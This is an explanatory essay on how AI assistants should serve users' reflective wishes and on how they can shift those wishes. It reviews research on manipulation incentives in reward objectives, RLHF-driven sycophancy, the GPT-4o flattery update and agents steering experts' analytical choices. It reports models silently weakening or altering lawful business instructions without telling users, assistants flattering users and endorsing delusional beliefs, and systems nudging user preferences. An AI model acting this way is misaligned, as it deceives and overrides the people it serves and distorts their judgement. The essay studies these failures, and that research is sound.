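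Blair and colleagues found that a model predicts people better when it can read a reflective conversation with them, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that structured reflection is beneficial. Only seven participants in the first study and one in the second went back to revise their comments, so part of the benefit may come from the extra text, in which people explained views they already had. Everyone also labelled the cases after the dialogue, and no group skipped it, so the results don't show how far reflection changed the labels.

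In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. This could be reflection working as intended, or the system could have been predicting opinions it had given them 15 minutes earlier. One way to tell would be to ask participants a week later, perhaps with the considerations in a different order, whether they still stood by their answers. Blair and colleagues did not measure later endorsement, so the study supports the idea that a model can estimate what someone thinks just after a guided conversation, but leaves open whether that person would continue to think it.

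### Norms for the role instead of preferences

Developers could also stop looking for the end point of a user's reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. In its account, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between contexts. If the smoker wants to quit on Monday morning and wants a cigarette on Friday night, an assistant can't tell from the instruction "satisfy the user's preferences" which day's preferences to satisfy.

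"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role. A system with a narrow job would follow standards specific to its task, while an assistant that helps with everything would aim for the ideal of a good assistant. All the relevant stakeholders, including people other than the user, should negotiate and agree on these standards.

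In the smoker's case, the norm might be that an assistant mentions help with quitting if the user has ever shown interest, doesn't nag, and then fills a lawful order honestly. For the video feed, it might be that an assistant keeps to limits the user set earlier, tells the user when it is doing so, and lets them change the limits in some deliberate way. Doctors already work like this to some extent when they obtain consent for an operation without first settling what human welfare is. An outsider could check whether the assistant kept to such a norm by reading a record of the conversation, but nobody can check what the smoker would have concluded after ideal reflection.

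Still, part of being a good assistant is finding out what the user wants and helping them get it, so the norms are likely to involve preferences again. When the traveller asks for the cheapest flight, an assistant can't tell from a norm of serving clients faithfully how long a layover the traveller would tolerate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, because they object to treating preferences as basic, and an assistant may still need them as evidence.

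The requirement of agreement is harder to meet. The people a popular assistant affects will never all sit down and agree on its norms. If the right norms are the ones people *would* agree on in a fair negotiation, someone has to describe a fair negotiation without presupposing its outcome, and hope that it leads to roughly one set of norms. Individual reflection raises similar difficulties. They may be milder here, since people who disagree about how to live often agree on how a helper should treat them. This is a reason to expect norms to settle more about how an assistant should treat people than about its user's goals.

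### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Companies that build assistants have had to choose what those assistants should aim for, and two have published their choices at length. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. It explains helpfulness through five things Claude should attend to: the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally"; the final goals behind the request; the unstated standards a good answer should meet; the user's right to make decisions about their own life; and the user's wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing.

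Askell and Carlsmith accept the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, doing all the work for them helps them less. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, as many video feeds do. Yet they tell Claude not to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. These instructions conflict in the smoker's case, where concern for wellbeing weighs against the cigarettes but respect for autonomy favours filling the order. Anthropic mostly leaves the weighing to the model's judgement.

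OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and the new version has five core values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Within the boundaries OpenAI sets, the model should serve what people value, and it should treat their instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

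In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI also addresses reflection. The company rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally or chases immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more deliberately. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can mention that they may regret it. It should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

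OpenAI grants the four-premise argument's claims that reflection matters and that a model can sometimes guess where it leads, but it uses the guess as a reason to speak up and leaves the decision with the user. The smoker might hear about the nicotine gum but would still get the cigarettes. Anthropic's document would probably lead to the same result. The larger difference is in emphasis. Anthropic lists the user's long-term wellbeing as part of helpfulness, while OpenAI gives a central place to intent and to the user's ability to choose for themselves. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

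The hard cases remain difficult under both approaches. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers, where several considerations all point the same way, so a model learns little from them about difficult trade-offs. An angry email is an easy case of this kind, because a short delay does almost no harm. A request for one more hour of videos on the fortieth night in a row is harder, because the user has already heard the considerations many times and raising them again could be either caring or nagging.

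A written target also doesn't show what a model pursues. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. A test published in December 2026, *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026), suggests that the gap can be wide. It gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user.

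Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of the cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%. This behavior is almost exactly what Anthropic tells Claude not to do in its document. Askell and Carlsmith list a watered-down version of a task, delivered without an explanation, among the things they would be unhappy to see, and they want Claude to be open about any part of a task that it isn't helping with.

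The requests came from workplaces, so the rates may not carry over to cigarettes or video feeds. Some of the changes may also have protected other people, such as employees subject to a harsh HR policy, and had little to do with the user's own considered wishes. AlShikh counted departures from the instructions, so some users might have approved of the new wording, but they had no chance to because the models didn't point it out. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns of conversation and got an admission in 75.4% of them that the model had substituted its own judgement. Those admissions are weak evidence about why it made the changes, since a model under pressure may agree with whatever the user suggests. They also depend on the user noticing the change and asking about it.

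## When the assistant changes what the user wants

If an assistant suggests videos whenever its user has nothing planned, watching them night after night may be part of why the user later asks for more. The assistant has then helped create the request it fulfills. By shaping the user's preferences, it also shapes the standard by which the user will judge it. The user's satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant served them.

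An assistant can change what its user wants without anyone intending it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so a choice the user keeps repeating may come from an existing preference, from earlier exposure to those replies, or from both. A harmful pattern can develop even while the user and the system both pursue goals that look reasonable.

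### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant that never influenced anyone would be useless, so we have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Roughly, informing someone means giving them accurate, relevant facts and letting them draw their own conclusion. Persuading them means arguing for a conclusion with reasons they can examine. Manipulating them means leading them to a conclusion by bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness in it.

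The boundary between informing and persuading is blurry. Suppose the assistant mentions at 11 p.m. that the user slept five hours last night. That is a fact, but the assistant could instead have mentioned that a friend sent three of the videos and hopes to talk about them tomorrow. Each fact supports a different conclusion, so the assistant favours one by choosing which fact to mention.

Or suppose the user once said they wanted to be more patient with their daughter in the mornings, and the assistant brings her up whenever they ask to stay up another hour. This is a good reason to go to bed, and the user supplied it. But if it works mainly because the user feels guilty at that hour, using it is close to manipulation. The assistant can also manipulate the user without making an argument, for example by truthfully announcing new videos when it has learned that the user finds it hardest to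 say no.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, suggests that influence can be acceptable if it helps people towards goals they already have, if they can see it happening, and if they know enough to refuse it. It adds that an evaluator has to both detect the influence and compare it with the user's goals. This approach works well for the badly timed announcements, but it is harder to apply when the influence changes the goals themselves.

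### The same user a month later

Suppose a user assigns a value of 10 to a quiet evening and 4 to an evening on the feed. A month of nudging from the assistant then changes these values.

| | Quiet evening | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 4 |
| After a month of nudging | 2 | 12 |

By the user's current values, the assistant should leave them alone, because they value a quiet evening at 10 and the feed at 4. The answer changes if each outcome is rated by the values the user would have afterward. A user left alone would still value quiet evenings at 10, but a user nudged toward the feed would value it at 12, so nudging scores higher. The arithmetic is correct and the user is sincere in both cases.

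A 12 from the later self and a 10 from the earlier self may not be on the same scale. That seems a fair objection to the second comparison, but it doesn't protect the user, because a system trained to raise its total ratings will add the numbers anyway.

The user's present self probably shouldn't always decide. If the example involved piano practice instead of the feed, with the same numbers, a user who started out preferring quiet evenings would love the piano after a month of encouragement. Many people would be grateful for that change.

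### Whose judgement should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this problem into a general model. In a standard Markov decision process, a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action a can change the person as well as the world's state s:

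(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) ~ T(· | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The reward R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) depends on θ, the user's cognitive state, so different versions of the user can score the same events differently. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The developer then has to choose which versions' scores count, and Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to do so.

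| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end, for every moment | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The self at the start, for every moment | Locks in old preferences, and can still reward changing the user |
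| Natural shifts reward | The selves the user would have become without the system | Gives up on helping users improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self living through each moment, with preferences changing only as they would have anyway | Often allows nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
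| Privileged reward | One self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the user |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often allows nothing but inaction |

With real-time reward, nudging the user towards the feed lowers reward at first and raises it later. If the user's values change only at the end of the month, the assistant loses 6 points on each of 30 evenings, or 180 in total. It then gains 2 points each evening, so it takes another 90 evenings to recover the loss, and an assistant that plans more than 120 evenings ahead will nudge. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where the user has two possible selves and can't return to the original one. If the influenced self's average long-run reward is higher than any available without the influence, a system maximizing real-time reward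 will influence the user once it plans far enough ahead.

Planning less far ahead would remove the assistant's incentive to change what the user wants, but it would leave others, such as the incentive to show clickbait. Clickbait gets attention immediately and reduces trust later, so a system with a short planning horizon accounts only for the attention. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

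Final reward makes nudging even more attractive, because the later self also values the month of unwanted evenings at 12, so that month no longer counts against nudging. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, since people compare answers after reading them.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward ignores the user's later preferences but can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate it once he is one. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Initial reward also protects whatever preferences the user starts with, so an assistant that first meets the user after the month of nudging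 will defend the feed, even if the user later starts to miss quiet evenings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar fault in personalisation, which targets the preferences an assistant currently infers and so doesn't allow for the user changing.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. A policy, or way of acting, π must satisfy

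EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU is the expected total reward and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. Nudging towards the feed fails, because today's self gets 4 instead of 10. Encouraging piano practice fails for exactly the same reason, so the rule that protects the user from the feed also costs them the piano.

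Today's user may wish they enjoyed the piano but not wish they enjoyed the feed, which might distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, so the model can't directly represent that wish. The model also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for an assistant that already runs somebody's calendar.

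Carroll and colleagues use small, invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve. I think acceptable help is the right standard for assistants too. An assistant might be a decent influence without being optimal according to every version of its user.

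### Putting limits on the whole path

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction too often. They propose that a system try to improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, while keeping the whole path of change within five constraints.

One constraint limits conflict between layers of preference, such as an urge to watch videos and a commitment to being a patient parent. Another limits how far and how fast the person's preferences move. The system must also not increase the factual errors behind those preferences, and when it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. The remaining constraint, reflective endorsement, limits later dissatisfaction:

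D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole path, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end of it, and ε_refl is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed. D_refl is high when the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available change to the path.

The nudged user now values the feed at 12 and a quiet evening at 2, so if someone described a month without nudges, they would be glad to have missed it. Their dissatisfaction is about zero, so the nudging satisfies the constraint. A clumsier assistant that left the user torn between the feed and quiet evenings might well fail. This constraint alone can therefore favour the assistant that changes its user most thoroughly.

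The later self's opinion is still useful evidence, because people who learn an instrument or stop drinking often understand the change better afterwards than they could have before. Their approval is better evidence if it survives conditions the assistant didn't control, such as several weeks without the assistant or a full account of how it influenced them. The pianist probably wouldn't mind learning that the assistant had scheduled reminders, but the person on the feed might be furious to learn that it had waited until they were lonely. Even this test can fail, because someone whose values have changed enough may approve of the method as well, so their approval alone can't show that the influence was acceptable.

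Kanwal and Tran don't rely on that constraint alone, since the others apply too. Their limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences with those under a baseline policy. One measure they suggest is straight-line distance, which gives the move from (10, 4) to (2, 12) a size of √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. A tight enough limit would block that move, but it would also block the move towards the piano, which is exactly as large. The limit applies to the sum of the gaps at every step, so a lasting change adds to the total each evening, however welcome it is.

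Much therefore depends on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. They concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. They leave the measures and tolerances open, so they mostly identify what a developer would have to decide.

Any such limit requires someone to detect the influence, which user ratings may not reveal. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalisation changed people's decisions without detectably changing how they evaluated the AI, except that those who received context-based personalisation reported feeling more influenced. Anthropic has also looked for distorted value judgements in real conversations, but an experiment can measure influence more directly by randomly assigning what the assistant favours.

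### Experts and an agent with a random opinion

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Anthropic published it as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

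The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by adjusting their levels or by difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time
- assessing the full membership or only the enrolled farms
- weighting farms by production or counting each one equally

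In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), coin flips decided which option a participant's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to make an honest case, not to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the option the agent leaned towards in 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An agent leaning towards an option made participants 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

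The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence the conclusion a good deal by influencing the choices that lead to it, without arguing for the conclusion itself.

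Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Cornelißen reports that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned, and that participants who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

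None of this shows that the participants made mistakes. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice, but both options here were defensible. Someone who sees little difference between two methods can sensibly take the one a competent colleague suggests. The participants knew the statistics but were new to the subject matter, and the agent may have given them good reasons. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along.

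The agent's help may even have improved the work overall. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Those figures measure the agent's help as a whole, not whether it was good to follow its leanings.

The trial does show that participants' choices mostly didn't depend on their own views. If the coins had landed differently, many of the same people would have signed a different analysis and probably defended it with the other set of arguments. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them, so a cooperative that hires an analyst for their judgement may be getting the agent's judgement instead.

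The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over directly to ordinary use, because the researchers told the agent to take a side, used one task with synthetic data, and measured judgements made within about an hour, not lasting changes in what people want. They also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Still, agents lean without instructions too. In a check with no assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same model, their agreement could look like independent confirmation when much of it comes from the model.

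Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Asking first would help show when an agent has changed someone's mind. In the trial, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions, so there was often no earlier view to compare with the final choice. Asking first may not do much to prevent the change, because people who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed.

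## User approval as a training target

In Anthropic's trial, an agent drew experts towards its own opinions. People's tastes also shape assistants. Before most users try an assistant, its developers collect signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up in an app or a rater's choice between two answers, and train it to produce more of whatever people approved of.

Suppose a user has lent their brother money, is angry that he has repaid only half, and asks an assistant whether to send him a harsh message. The assistant could tell the user they're right and sharpen the wording. Or it could point out that the brother has paid something every month, and suggest a phone call first. The user will probably rate the answer within a minute, before the brother has read anything. If the user then loses a relationship they care about because of the message, their positive rating still stays in the training data.

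Approval is often a reasonable proxy for serving the user. Someone whose program keeps crashing will rightly press thumbs-down. Approval is less reliable when the consequences arrive later or when the user can't judge the answer. It is probably least reliable when the question is about the user's own conduct, since most people enjoy hearing that they behaved well. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

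### How a small bias grows

The preference model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that people will choose one answer over the other. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer about the brother to the frank one, the model has to score the agreeable answer slightly higher, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, to predict that preference.

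Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, partly so that the assistant doesn't learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer y the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_start is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives agreeable and frank answers equally often and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The assistant now agrees about 98% of the time.

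| β | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the assistant agrees as often as the raters preferred it to. With a weaker penalty, it nearly always agrees, which no rater asked for, and the 40% of judgements that favoured frankness hardly affect its answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an assistant more sycophantic. When a user holds a false belief, light training increases sycophancy if, among the answers the starting model would give, those that endorse the belief score higher on average than those that correct it. Under heavy training the averages matter less, and a few flattering answers with very high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy.

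The size of the change also depends on the starting model. In the example, a model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would end at about 37%, but one that began at 0.01% would stay below 1%. A model that almost always states the facts, whatever the user thinks, is therefore fairly safe from this effect. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from adding sycophancy, though it would not remove any that the starting model already had.

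The 98% figure applies when training reaches its optimum and the two answers differ only in agreeableness. In practice, training may stop well short of the optimum, and answers differ in many ways at once. The example therefore shows how a modest bias could grow, but not how much it will.

### The GPT-4o update

Researchers have had reason to expect problems from training on user approval since 2023, when a team led by Mrinank Sharma published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which reported sycophancy in five assistants. The team also analyzed existing preference data and, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

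On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

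Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just added the same kind of signal to the model's training. The users' approval was therefore weak evidence that the model served their interests.

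OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode wasn't a clean experiment, and the company called its own explanation an early assessment. But it did admit in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if trial users liked the model.

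### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a flattering assistant affects how people treat one another.

The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 11,587 questions and statements about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

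Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of the forum's quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an AI model that either took their side or didn't.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair. Making the tone warmer or more machine-like made no detectable difference to these judgements, nor did telling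 people that the reply came from an AI or a human.

People nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who saw only these ratings would choose the agreeable model, even though it left people less willing to make up with each other.

Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. The results therefore don't show whether agreeable advice made people surer of themselves than they would have been without any advice. In the live conversations, participants told their own side of the story, and some may well have been in the right. The experiments also measured people's intentions only shortly after the exchange, so someone who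 didn't feel like apologising then might still have done so the next day.

The harm extends beyond quarrels. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that using a chatbot to test a mistaken hunch can make people more confident in it.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often assistants lead people astray in ordinary use. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

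| What the conversation could distort | How it could happen | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The user comes to accept something false | The assistant confirms what the user already suspects |
| Value judgements | The assistant's moral verdict replaces the user's | The assistant judges somebody's character, for example calling a partner "toxic" |
| Actions | The user hands over a choice that depends on their values | The assistant writes a complete script, such as a message to send |

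The harsh message to the brother could involve all three. The assistant might confirm that he never meant to repay, call him selfish, and then write the text.

The researchers used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations and another to grade the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each distortion. The grades fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, which is fairly loose agreement on a four-level scale.

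Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. When moderate cases are included, the rate rises to about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development.

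The assistant rarely invented claims outright. More often, users looked for confirmation, the assistant supplied it, and the users built on it. In some severe cases, the assistant endorsed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the claims grew more elaborate as the conversation went on.

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in this set over the year, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

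They then looked for signs that the harm had really happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have made a judgement or taken an action against their own values. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because regret was often the sign that identified the second group. But users can also mark an assistant down only for harm they have noticed, and someone who has just become convinced of a false conspiracy theory doesn't realize they have been harmed.

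Some users sent texts drafted by Claude to partners, relatives and people they were dating, and later told it they regretted doing so, in remarks the researchers paraphrase as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message don't necessarily tell the chatbot.

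The much larger figures for potential harm need careful reading. A doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and the explanation, yet most patients are better off for seeing one. For actions, a conversation counts as having this potential if the user hands over a choice that depends on their values. A user who dreads writing to an ex-partner may want someone else to find the words, and may still be glad of the help a year later. Sharma and colleagues accept that the higher ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. Telling that desire apart from a lapse of judgement would require going back to users later, but the researchers saw only single conversations.

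The ratings also covered whole conversations, came only from people who chose to give them, and couldn't show how the same people would have rated a different answer. Users may have liked something else about the flagged conversations, such as their length or warmth.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected those the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did little to change the share that were disempowering. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and its scores seemed roughly unaffected by disempowerment, which users' own ratings appeared to reward. Careful training of the preference model may therefore remove some of the bias in raw approval, but here it didn't create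 a preference for less disempowering answers.

### The dispute over the cause

Three papers from late 2026 question how much training on user approval is to blame. Two of them compare models at successive stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Many developers do this between pretraining and preference training.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three existing sycophancy tests on three small model families whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. The scores below are averages over the three families.

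| Sycophantic behaviour | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points on opinions for the model OLMo 3. It came from a further training stage that rewarded answers a program could check and did not directly use human approval.

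Yang and colleagues also scored the training data, using a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with agreement. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Within the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the data was biased towards agreement, but this bias didn't change the models much.

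The paper's title overstates its evidence, however. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates their answers could learn a tendency to agree that originated with human raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and couldn't rule it out.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the prompt already contained a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

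They also distinguished between how strongly a claim moves a model and how firmly the model already held its answer. Suppose one model favours the right answer by 4 points in log-odds and another by 2, and a user's mistaken claim moves both 3 points toward the wrong answer. Only the second model changes its answer, though the claim influences both equally. Training after pretraining made models hold their answers two to twenty times more firmly, so a test that counts changed answers can make a model look more independent than it is.

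Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Models mostly began giving way in conversation after pretraining. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually dropped at most about 20% of their correct answers. Released models often dropped more than half of the answers they had little confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of the ones they were most confident in.

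For pretrained models, this seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that such models gave way 59% to 78% of the time. But Yang and colleagues used stronger objections, which escalated to arguments and citations. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a different answer, the pretrained model behind the Tülu 3 family switched about half the time, close to the 59% that Yang and colleagues found for the same model. Differences in how the user objects may therefore explain much of the conflict. Both papers found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way than it had been after fine-tuning.

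Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared possible sources of sycophancy. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. In three datasets of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The researchers call this signal weak and note that it was often strongest when the user was right.

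Most of their comparisons were ties, though. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections. That is close to the 60% that strong training turned into 98% in the worked example, so even a weak preference in the data can matter. A good preference model might learn to reward agreement only when the user is right, but not all of the data would train it to do so. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in the Community Alignment project, which recruited from five countries, slightly disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these collections, so their results don't show how much of the bias would survive training.

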